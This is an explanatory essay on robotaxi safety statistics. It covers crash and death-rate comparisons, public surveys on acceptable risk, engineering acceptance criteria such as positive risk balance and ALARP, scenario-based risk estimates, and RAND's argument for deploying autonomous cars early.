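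Jang studied these fleets without mileage data by comparing how often their cars struck other vehicles and were struck in rear-end crashes. Among human drivers, every rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the ratio is 1. For driverless cars in the more severe rear-end crashes, the ratio was 0.12, or about one striking car for every eight struck. Excluding Waymo, it was 0.14, though with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.45, so other companies' cars also seem to be struck more often than they strike. The ratio does not measure how often the cars crash, since a fleet that crashed ten times as often as people could have the same ratio.

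Riggs, the University of San Francisco professor, likewise says in the Los Angeles Times that the best self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the industry as a whole.

### Why deaths are hard to compare

At least three people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars with no driver. In January 2025, a collision in San Francisco between at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. In August 2026, police said a car in Dallas hit a man, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes. None of them has a published investigation as detailed as the NTSB's account of the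 2018 death in Tempe.

Three deaths are too few to give a reliable rate, and having none at all would prove less than one might expect. Suppose deaths happen independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of no deaths in n miles is then e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American traffic death rate at 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022 and between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. A fleet would need to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below 1.34, or about 270 million to show that it is below 1.1.

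In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did this calculation using a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. They pointed out that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Waymo (2026) put its total at more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so it drove about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, it covers 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

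Waymo's total mileage is now close to RAND's figure, but two of the three deaths happened within those miles. Each death raises the upper limit on the estimated death rate and the distance needed.

| Deaths so far | 95% upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.34 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 224 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 354 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 470 million |
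| 3 | 7.8 / n | 579 million |

Two deaths in 271.3 million miles put the upper limit on Waymo's death rate at 2.3 per 100 million miles. A fleet with the national average death rate would be expected to have 3.6 deaths over that distance, and would have two or fewer about 30% of the time. If no one else died, the upper limit would fall to the national average at 470 million miles, which Waymo would reach around the middle of 2027 at its recent pace. But even a fleet with half the human death rate would be expected to have about three deaths by then. Such a fleet would typically need about 900 million miles to show that its death rate is below the national average. Over that distance it would have six deaths, compared with twelve for human drivers.

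One can reasonably object that these deaths should not count against Waymo if its cars did not cause them. The national rate strengthens this objection because it counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, so it is closer to the rate at which drivers cause deaths than to the rate at which they are involved in them. If Waymo's cars caused no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the rate at which they cause deaths is 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly below 1.34. This would show at most that Waymo's cars cause somewhat fewer deaths than the average driver, and only if the early reports about fault are right.

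The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's roads because it includes driving on country roads, on freeways and in snow. Waymo advises against using national averages. It says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone, so it reports them together with serious injuries. Combining them makes a difference detectable after far fewer miles, because human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have 21 serious crashes per 100 million miles, about 16 times the national death rate. But the combined figure doesn't show whether robotaxis reduce deaths by as much as they reduce serious injuries.

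Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would rarely cause the kinds of deaths that people cause by speeding or drinking. But simulations based on human crashes can't show the kinds of deaths that only robotaxis would cause.

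### Injuries from braking

Robotaxis can injure people without hitting anything. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that test drivers for Waymo and Zoox suffered at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. The figure comes from workplace safety records that the news site TechCrunch obtained. These records are incomplete because American companies have to report only some workplace injuries. According to Engadget, braking was the most common cause, often in response to debris that wasn't there.

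Zoox's test drivers told TechCrunch that in July 2026 the cars were still braking too hard, at almost any speed, when the software wrongly detected something in the road. Hard braking can injure someone even when the hazard is real. One Waymo test driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path. The braking was justified if the car would otherwise have hit a child, though an earlier and gentler response might have protected both the child and the driver.

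None of the figures for driverless cars include these injuries, because a person was behind the wheel. The comparisons count only crashes, so they would also miss a similar injury to a robotaxi passenger if the car touched nothing. The human benchmark leaves out such injuries too, but the omission still favours robotaxis if they brake hard without cause more often than people do. Neither company has published how many test miles the 24 injuries came from, so nobody can say whether such injuries are common enough to matter beside the 183 injury crashes in Waymo's driverless record.

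### How a good total can hide a rare failure

Suppose human drivers would have 400 injury crashes over 100 million miles, two of which would injure a child getting off a school bus. A robotaxi fleet has 80 injury crashes over the same distance, but ten of them injure a child getting off a school bus.

| | Human drivers | Robotaxis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children getting off school buses | 2 | 10 | Five times as many |
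| All other injury crashes | 398 | 70 | 82% fewer |
| Total | 400 | 80 | 80% fewer |

Positive risk balance is the criterion that automated driving should cause less total harm than the human driving it replaces. The fleet easily meets this criterion, even though it is five times as dangerous as human drivers to one group of children.

The company might not notice this for a long time. On average, the fleet would have one such injury in its first 10 million miles, with a 37% chance of having none. A single injury would prove little, since human drivers would have at least one over the same distance about 18% of the time.

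Dividing crashes into types reveals a particular failure only if one of the types isolates it. Waymo uses eleven types, and a single type includes all pedestrian crashes. If two of its seven pedestrian injury crashes had involved school buses, the reduction in pedestrian injury crashes would still be 93%, even if human drivers would have had almost no school bus crashes of this kind over the same distance.

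Injury totals don't include failures that have not yet hurt anyone, so Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is consistent with its record at school buses and with California's decision to ban its driverless cars from freeways. The 82% comparison also excludes freeway driving.

A rare failure also hurts more people as a fleet grows. If the imaginary fleet expanded to a billion miles a year and its fault wasn't fixed, it would injure about 100 children a year as they got off school buses, compared with 20 for human drivers, even though it would still injure 80% fewer people in total.

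## Surveys of the risk people will accept

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, found that people in China wanted self-driving cars to be about five times as safe as human drivers. A robotaxi fleet that injures 80% fewer people than human drivers is five times as safe. The study showed 499 people a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked whether they would never accept the risk, find it hard to accept, find it easy to accept, or fully accept it. About half judged these as risks from human-driven cars, and the rest as risks from self-driving cars. The study did not ask anyone how many times safer self-driving cars should be.

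The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the death rates that equal shares of the two groups would accept. The accepted rate for self-driving cars was a fifth to a quarter of the rate for human-driven ones. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a similar result. The table shows the yearly risk of death that half of each group accepted.

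| | From human-driven cars | From self-driving cars | Actual traffic death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 5,300 |
| South Korea | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 12,000 |

The absolute figures are a poor guide to how much risk people will tolerate. China's actual road death rate is about 90 times the rate that half the respondents accepted from human drivers, yet people there still use the roads. Liu, Wang and Vincent suggest that people tolerate more risk than they call acceptable because they need cars. The ratio between the two groups is more informative, since both judged the same list of risks. But the ratio varied with the type of harm and between countries. For injuries, it averaged 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

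Interviewers found respondents in places such as parks and shopping malls, so neither sample represents its country. One of the researchers called the original survey "not conclusive" in the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*

Liu, Wang and Vincent also asked 120 young Koreans to rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how acceptable they found the risk of a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. They rated it 4.6, the same as another group had rated the risk of an ordinary taxi. A self-driving taxi only as safe as the average driver had scored 4.0, so the fivefold improvement raised the rating by about 0.6 points. The researchers didn't test any level between one and five times as safe, and a threefold improvement might have done nearly as well.

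### Drivers who think they are better than average

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) looked for the source of these demands in three studies of 4,566 Americans. In the first, they asked 873 people how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked another 872 the same about a human ride-sharing driver. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. Both groups also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%.

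That is more plausible than it sounds. If a tenth of drivers caused half of all crashes and everyone drove the same distance, the other nine-tenths could each have 44% fewer crashes than the average. The slider also didn't let people say they were worse than average. For the second study, Shariff and colleagues therefore asked 896 people to rank themselves among American drivers. The median answer was the 76th percentile. Half of all drivers can't be in the safest quarter, so many of these people must have overrated themselves, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect.

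People who rated their own driving as safer also wanted a safer car. In the first study, respondents who thought they were more than 75% safer than average had less than a quarter of the odds that less confident respondents had of accepting a car that was 75% safer. In the second study, which used ranks, the more confident respondents had about half the odds.

The third study suggests that overconfidence may not be the cause. Shariff and colleagues told half of 1,925 online participants about the better-than-average effect. The informed half ranked their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, while the other half chose the 73rd. The informed half also demanded less of a human driver, but their demands on a self-driving car did not measurably differ from the other half's.

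YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a more recent poll of 1,112 American adults in May 2026, supports the same conclusion. 72% thought a car would be safer if they drove it themselves, and 8% thought a driverless car would be safer. When the alternative was a car driven by an average person, 65% thought the person would be safer and 7% the driverless car. Most Americans' preference for a human driver evidently doesn't depend on thinking highly of their own driving.

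### Choice, control and trust

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of existing activities. He estimated that people accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. If the same pattern held for robotaxis, pedestrians would accept much less risk than passengers, who choose to ride.

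But pedestrians don't choose the risk from human drivers either, so lack of choice alone can't explain their preference for human drivers in YouGov's survey. There, 61% of respondents thought a car driven by an average person was safer to meet at a crosswalk, and only 11% chose a driverless car. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) says that researchers mostly ask how risky people find self-driving cars and neglect how risky they find human drivers, though YouGov asked about both.

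| Role | Would feel safe with human drivers | Would feel safe with driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 81% | 29% |
| Pedestrian in a city | 65% | 27% |
| Driver in a city | 69% | 31% |

The share who would feel safe is 52 points lower for passengers and 38 points lower for pedestrians. If people objected mainly to imposed risk, one would expect the larger difference among pedestrians. This is only weak evidence against Starr's explanation, because someone can feel unsafe and still find the risk acceptable. A proper test would vary whether people had chosen the risk from a self-driving car, which none of these researchers did.

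Loss of control fits the passengers' answers better. *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025) reports that 73% of more than 1,000 British drivers surveyed would trust their own judgment over the car's systems. On average, people in the third study by Shariff and colleagues wanted a human taxi driver to be at the 68th percentile for safety, 18 points above the middle-ranked driver, and a self-driving car to be at the 79th, another 11 points higher. Loss of control can't explain much of those 11 points, because a passenger in an ordinary taxi also has little control beyond asking the driver to slow down.

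Liu, Wang and Vincent tested whether trust and fear explain why people accept less risk from self-driving cars. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, each with the average safety of human drivers, and then repeated the study with 273 Korean students. In both studies, students trusted the self-driving car less than the taxi driver and feared it more. Lower trust statistically accounted for their lower acceptance of the risk, but greater fear did not. Fear mattered about three times as much as trust for the Korean students' willingness to ride, so a person might accept the risk in principle and still be too frightened to get in. Because the students gave all these ratings at the same time, the results can't show that low trust caused low acceptance.

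These questions measured trust in the driving, and there is less evidence about trust in the companies. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* describes a poll of 1,077 registered voters in which 30% of progressives viewed self-driving cars negatively, compared with 10% of moderates. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, suggests that mistrust of corporations may be one reason. San Francisco's former transportation chief instead cites lost jobs. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing people identical crash records from different companies. After Cruise failed to tell regulators that its car had dragged a woman, people had good reason to distrust a company even if its cars drove well.

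### Blame and publicised crashes

Liu, Wang and Vincent cite two findings that seem to conflict but concern different judgments: how bad a crash is, and how to divide the blame for it. Liu, Du and Xu found that people judged crashes involving self-driving cars to be more severe than equivalent crashes of conventional cars, and were less willing to accept them. Awad, Levine and colleagues found that people blame a driver more than the automated car when both make mistakes.

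The finding about blame applies to cases like the one in Tempe, where the software misjudged a pedestrian while the operator was watching a television show. A robotaxi has no driver to take the larger share of the blame, so the finding doesn't show how much people would blame the software, the company or a remote assistant.

People may also judge harm more harshly when it comes from a product meant to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003), whose participants awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Participants also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. They accepted nearly twice the total chance of a bad outcome to avoid harm from the vaccine itself. Shariff and colleagues suspect that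 promises of safety make robotaxi crashes feel like a betrayal too, but the experiments did not involve cars.

In a survey by the American Automobile Association in October 2017, 63% of Americans said they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In April 2018, the month after the fatal crash in Tempe, 73% said so. Shariff and colleagues mention fatal crashes involving Tesla's software as another likely cause of the increase, and two national polls can't separate the effects.

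Opinion has since moved in different directions. According to Gallup, Americans are less confident in the safety of driverless cars than they were in 2018. In San Francisco, where Cruise's car dragged the woman in 2023, 42% of voters in the poll considered self-driving cars a good thing and 18% reacted negatively. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of the company worsened in 2026 even as more of them considered using it. A crash or recall may therefore damage a company's reputation without reducing demand for rides.

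### People who have ridden in a robotaxi

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Of those who had ridden in a driverless car, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of those who had not.

Riding may have made riders comfortable, or comfortable people may have been more willing to ride. Pew's figures allow for either. About 7% of all adults are comfortable, but only about 2% are comfortable and have ridden, so all the comfortable riders could have felt that way before they rode.

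Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) gives better evidence of a change. In a survey by Cox Automotive, which provides services to the car trade, 83% of riders said their opinion of the cars had improved after a ride. But they were recalling their earlier opinions, and people who expected to hate a ride had mostly avoided taking one. One in five of Cox's respondents had ridden, compared with 5% of Pew's and about 7% of the 8,567 adults surveyed by the TBD National Center, so Cox's sample may not be typical.

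Seeing the cars around may also make people more confident in them. InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis* reports that in a 2024 study by J.D. Power, a consumer research company, 76% of riders were confident in the cars, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% of the general population. Riding can't explain the 14-point difference between the last two groups. That difference may understate the effect of exposure, because some of the most confident people in those cities had already become riders and so weren't counted among the non-riders. But cities that get robotaxis first may have had more enthusiasts to begin with.

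Riders can feel comfortable in a robotaxi without being convinced that it drives better than a person. According to CBT News, J.D. Power found that almost 60% of both riders and non-riders thought a robotaxi was not more capable than a human driver. An uneventful ride can make someone less afraid, but it gives them almost no information about how often such cars injure people.

### The same risk in different words

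Shariff and colleagues cite 37,000 American traffic deaths in 2018, and they gave respondents 1 in 600 as an illustrative lifetime chance of dying in a crash. The table shows how different safety improvements would change both numbers if they applied to every car.

| Times as safe | Fewer deaths | Deaths a year | Lifetime chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | 33,300 | 1 in 667 |
| 2 | 50% | 18,500 | 1 in 1,200 |
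| 5 | 80% | 7,400 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100 | 99% | 370 | 1 in 60,000 |

"80% fewer deaths" and 7,400 deaths a year describe the same cars, but someone impressed by the first figure may balk at the second. Going from 80% to 99% fewer deaths cuts the remaining deaths by a factor of 20, though the step looks modest. In Cox's survey, 64% of people who had never ridden wanted the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, which could mean any row of the table except perhaps the first.

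The choice of comparison can matter far more than the unit. In China, the ratio between the risks people accepted from self-driving and human-driven cars was similar whether deaths were expressed per person or per kilometre driven. But to meet the risk level that half the respondents accepted, self-driving cars would need to be about 4 times as safe when compared with the risk accepted from human drivers, and about 376 times as safe when compared with actual traffic deaths.

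Mixing measures can also confuse people. In their second study, Shariff and colleagues explained that a car "50% safer" would halve the chance of dying, then asked respondents what percentage of drivers the car would have to be safer than. Someone who wanted half the risk might have moved the slider to 50, which meant a car no safer than the median driver. None of these studies randomly assigned people to see the same risk as a percentage, a count of deaths or a comparison with human drivers, so they can't show how much the wording alone changes the answer.

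### Stated limits, actual choices and justified ones

Most people who could take a robotaxi haven't. In YouGov's May poll, 19% said driverless taxis were available in their city or town, and about one in six of them had ridden in one. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had recently used such a service. Risk may not be the reason the others hadn't, since many people drive their own cars and rarely take any taxi. A better test would offer people a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi with the same price and wait, and record which they took.

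Pollsters have asked only hypothetically whether people would choose a human driver or a robotaxi. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 British adults, 85% said they would choose the human driver if price and convenience were equal. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes an American poll in which 32% would do so even if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. The article reports the poll second-hand, but if the figure is right, no reduction in injuries would persuade these people to choose a robotaxi.

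Whether people would be justified in accepting the risk depends partly on how safe the cars are, which they may misjudge. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would make its cars about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers by that measure, more than the Chinese or Korean respondents asked for on average. Under the less favourable assumptions in the previous section, the figure would be about 1.8. The cars would still be safer than an average driver, yet only 7% of Americans told YouGov that a driverless car was safer to ride in. Some of the rest may have been thinking of other companies' cars, for which there is much less evidence, while others may be rejecting a car that already meets their own standard.

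Even if people had correct beliefs about crash rates, that would not settle what a city should allow. Shariff and colleagues asked what would persuade someone to ride, but a city's decision also affects pedestrians, who can't avoid robotaxis as easily as a worried passenger can take another taxi. In YouGov's survey, 51% of respondents opposed allowing driverless taxis in their city or town, while 31% were in favour. Liu, Wang and Vincent call the acceptable level of risk a political matter and say their proposed limits are not ready for regulators to apply.

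## Ways of calculating an acceptable injury rate

Engineers have rules for setting a limit on risk without polling the public. ISO 21448 requires developers to choose an acceptance criterion, and Betschinske and colleagues list four principles the standard offers for deriving it. Each principle compares the car with something different, so a fleet can pass under one and fail under another. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), showing that a car is "safe enough" takes an argument as well as a number.

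### Where the rules come from

Positive risk balance owes much of its standing to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which Germany's transport minister appointed in 2016. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives. In its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the commission concluded that a state may not license automated driving unless it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. If it meets that condition, technically unavoidable risks are no reason to keep the cars off the road. On its own, this rule would permit a fleet that did 1% less harm. But the commission also wanted the cars to prevent accidents wherever practically possible, which is a much stricter standard.

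The French railway rule *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB) requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. A new train can therefore be worse in one respect if it is better in others. For a fleet that replaces human drivers, GAMAB is much the same as positive risk balance. The two rules differ once a city has robotaxis, because a new fleet may then have to be as safe as the existing robotaxis, and the standard rises with each generation.

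German engineers developed a rule called minimum endogenous mortality (MEM). *Railway applications*, a European railway report, lists it beside the French rule as a way to set tolerable hazard rates. MEM starts from the lowest death rate of any age group in rich countries, that of children between about 5 and 15. The usual version puts this rate at 2 deaths a year per 10,000 children and allows any one technical system to add a twentieth of that, or 1 death a year per 100,000 people. American traffic kills about 13 people per 100,000 each year, so human driving would fail this test.

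A British rule requires risks to be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a rockfall, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The rule sets no fixed injury rate. It would permit a dangerous fleet if nobody could make it safer with reasonable expense and effort, so British safety regulators also set an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the expense.

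### Two fleets in one city

Suppose a city of a million people drives 10 billion miles a year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the American rates for 2021 at 1.36 deaths and 76 injuries per 100 million miles. At those rates, the city has 136 deaths and 7,600 injuries a year. A robotaxi company wants to take over a tenth of the driving. Human drivers would cause 13.6 deaths and 760 injuries a year over those miles.

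One candidate fleet causes 12.2 deaths and 684 injuries a year, which is 10% less harm than human drivers cause, and its makers have already taken every precaution worth its cost. Another causes 2.7 deaths and 152 injuries a year, which is 80% less harm, but its makers have refused to slow it down beside parked vans and school queues. Slowing down there would cost $2 million a year in lost time and prevent a tenth of the second fleet's remaining harm. Preventing that harm is worth about $4.2 million a year if the city values preventing a death at $10 million and an injury at $100,000.

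The last column of the table shows the 80% fleet after it has taken over all the city's driving. The second comparison for the French rule is an older robotaxi fleet that is 70% safer than human drivers.

| Rule | 10% fleet, a tenth of the driving | 80% fleet, a tenth of the driving | 80% fleet, all the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| French rule, against human drivers | Passes | Passes | Passes |
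| French rule, against the older robotaxis | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (10 deaths a year in this city) | Fails, with 12.2 | Passes, with 2.7 | Fails, with 27 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Passes | Fails until it slows down | Fails until it slows down |

The 80% fleet would fail the mortality rule even though it would save 109 lives a year if it took over all the driving, because the rule counts the deaths the fleet causes but not those it prevents. That makes sense for a new chemical plant, which adds a danger nobody faced before, but much less sense for a car that replaces a more dangerous one.

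The British rule also becomes stricter as a fleet grows, but for a better reason, which is that the same safety spending prevents more harm when the fleet drives more miles. Suppose a team of engineers costing $30 million a year could prevent a quarter of the 80% fleet's remaining harm. At a billion miles, they would prevent $10.6 million worth of harm. Their cost would be 2.8 times the benefit, and the company could argue about whether that is "gross" disproportion. At 10 billion miles, they would prevent $106 million worth of harm, so the rule would require the company to hire them. Positive risk balance would never require this.

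Some engineers have proposed much stricter limits. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) aims to match commercial aviation, at 0.25 deaths per billion vehicle miles. The 80% fleet would have eleven times that rate. The paper's design target is equivalent to one fatal crash per 5 billion miles, and a fleet would have to drive 15 billion miles without a fatal crash to demonstrate that rate.

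*Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that some criteria limit deaths per year, others limit severe accidents per year, and others require only a positive balance. To compare a car's residual risk with any of these criteria, an engineer must first convert the risk into the right unit, which requires assumptions about how far the fleet drives and how many crashes are fatal.

### Adding up the risk of each scenario

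A developer can estimate an injury rate before a fleet has driven far by dividing the driving into scenarios. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe the method. Recorded traffic shows how often a car meets each scenario, and simulations show how often it crashes and how badly people are hurt. The total is

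risk = the sum, over all scenarios in the operating conditions, of exposure × crash probability × severity

The table applies this to three invented scenarios. Severity here means the average number of people injured per crash.

| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Crashes per encounter | Injuries per crash | Injuries per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another driver runs a red light | 40 | 1 in 500 | 0.8 | 64 |
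| A child runs out from behind a parked vehicle | 10 | 1 in 250 | 1 | 40 |
| The car ahead brakes hard | 2,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.4 | 16 |
| Total | | | | 120 |

The most common scenario contributes least to the total, so a developer who tested mainly ordinary braking would learn little about that total. The exposure figures can also be wrong for a robotaxi. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that developers often take them from records of human driving, but an automated car may behave differently and so meet different situations. The robotaxi in Santa Monica had just dropped off a passenger at a school, and a fleet that often does this will meet more children than the average driver.

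Reversing the same multiplication converts an acceptable injury rate into an acceptable rate of mistakes. Suppose a regulator allows one injury per 10 million miles from needless braking. Suppose also that another driver is following closely in a fifth of needless stops, that a twentieth of those drivers can't stop in time, and that a tenth of the resulting collisions injure someone. One needless stop in 1,000 then causes an injury, so the car may make one needless stop every 10,000 miles. A test of the car would need 30,000 miles without a needless stop, instead of 30 million miles without an injury. The shorter test is valid only if the drivers behind react as assumed. If the car brakes so abruptly that a quarter of the close followers can't stop in time, it will injure five times as many people as the regulator allowed while still meeting its target for needless stops.

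An unlisted scenario has no row in the table, so the sum counts its risk as zero. If the developer never thought of highway patrol cars holding back traffic because of debris, the total is still 120, however badly the car would behave there. The sum is therefore a minimum, even if the figures for the listed scenarios are perfect. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to gaps in the developers' knowledge, which leave the requirements incomplete and so lead to incomplete tests.

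Developers try to shrink the gap by pooling their scenario databases. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe two European projects, SUNRISE and SYNERGIES, that let a developer search many organisations' databases at once. SYNERGIES is also developing measures of how well a selection of scenarios covers a car's operating conditions. A pooled database will contain more rare events than any single company has recorded, but it will still lack events that none of the contributors has encountered.

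Driving on real roads can put an upper limit on injuries from unlisted scenarios, because an injury counts whether or not anyone foresaw how it would happen. If the 80% fleet records 152 injuries per billion miles and its scenarios explain 120, the other 32 must come from unlisted scenarios, mistaken estimates or chance. A newer fleet might have driven 100 million miles with no injury outside its list. By the 3/n limit, unlisted scenarios then cause at most 30 injuries per billion miles, with 95% confidence. That is small compared with the 760 that human drivers cause. But the limit for deaths from unlisted scenarios is also 30 per billion miles, more than twice the human total of 13.6. A sum over scenarios can therefore support a claim about injuries after far fewer miles than a claim about deaths.

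A limit on the total doesn't determine what the car should do at a particular van. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) proposes a maximum acceptable risk for each path, which the planner may exceed only if it has no other option. The paper compares this with speed limits, which already set a level of risk implicitly. Such a cap makes the car's choices easier to inspect, but the injury rate still depends on how often the car comes close to the cap. A car that does so ten times a mile accumulates ten times as much risk from those moments as one that does so once a mile.

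### When the best estimate passes and the upper limit fails

Suppose a new company's cars drive 10 million miles and injure five people, where human drivers would have injured 7.6. The best estimate is 34% fewer injuries, which meets the standard of positive risk balance. But the 95% upper limit for five injuries is 10.5, or 38% more than human drivers. A fleet no safer than human drivers would injure five or fewer people about 23% of the time. If the company drove 100 million miles and injured 50 people, the best estimate would be the same, but the upper limit would be about 63 injuries, compared with 76 for human drivers, so the fleet would pass even at the upper limit.

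Betschinske and colleagues describe a test in which a fleet counts as worse than the limit until the data make this implausible, so the burden of proof is on the developer. The shortest version allows no injuries and takes about 3.9 million miles if the limit is the human injury rate. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still fail it almost four times in five. A longer test that allows some injuries would fail fewer safe fleets. The developer must fix the distance in advance, because extending the test after a bad result until the figures looked better would give a dangerous fleet more than a 5% chance of passing.

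A regulator could instead allow the cars until someone shows that they are worse than human drivers. The company with five injuries would easily pass that test. Both regulators would have read the data correctly, but they disagree about who should bear the risk while the evidence is weak, and no formula for the acceptable rate settles that.

### RAND's argument for releasing cars early

All these rules apply to a fleet as it is on one date. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND asked how many people would die over the following decades if regulators waited for better cars. Their *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) describes a model that compares yearly deaths with and without automated cars. The user, not the model, supplies the assumptions about how fast travel grows, how much safer human-driven cars become, how quickly people adopt automated cars, how automated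 cars affect demand for travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older ones can receive upgrades.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two futures. In one, cars 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. By 2070, they save 1.1 million American lives. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars are then adopted faster and account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

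Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that Kalra and Groves used 500 possible futures to compare releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in the short term in nearly all conditions, and in the long term in every condition they explored. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a self-driving company, and says he had no influence on the work.

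A much simpler calculation shows when most of the lives are saved. If 40,000 people a year would die without automated cars, and adoption rises in a straight line to 80% of miles, the lives saved each year are 40,000 × the automated share of miles × the reduction in risk. With RAND's dates, early release saves about 840,000 lives by 2070 and waiting saves about 430,000. The totals are lower than RAND's, but the ratio is almost the same. Only about 57,000 of the 840,000 are saved in the first 15 years. Early release saves more lives mainly because it brings forward the years when most cars are automated and nearly perfect, and the 10% advantage at the start contributes very little.

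The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Future | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, improving to 90% by 2035 | 840,000 |
| Release in 2040 at 90% safer | 430,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, with no improvement | 96,000 |
| Release in 2030 at 90% safer, because developers improved the cars in private testing | 720,000 |
| Release in 2020, a ban after a crash in 2025, and a return in 2045 at 90% safer | 300,000 |

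If the cars don't improve, early release saves less than a quarter as many lives as waiting. If developers can perfect them within ten years without selling any, waiting leads to 120,000 extra deaths instead of 410,000.

### The case for waiting

Kalra herself raised the possibility that a backlash against a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could lead to a ban that halts the industry and causes the greatest loss of life. She thought the cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In reply to the objection that caution leads to more deaths, *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) similarly argues that the cars must behave acceptably to earn the public's trust. California's suspension of Cruise shows that one badly handled crash can take a fleet off the road, but Waymo kept operating, so such a crash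 need not stop the whole industry.

The link between deployment and learning looks weaker now than it did in 2017. RAND reasoned that small test fleets would improve slowly and that cars in wide use would learn much faster. But Waymo reported at least 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million driverless miles, a tiny distance by RAND's standards. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) lists ten American cities where the public could ride in Waymo's cars by early 2026, but at its recent pace the company drives only about 0.006% of the country's miles. Its cars evidently became far more than 10% safer without mass deployment. The same conclusion doesn't extend to rare failures, because a fleet has to drive a long way to encounter them at all.

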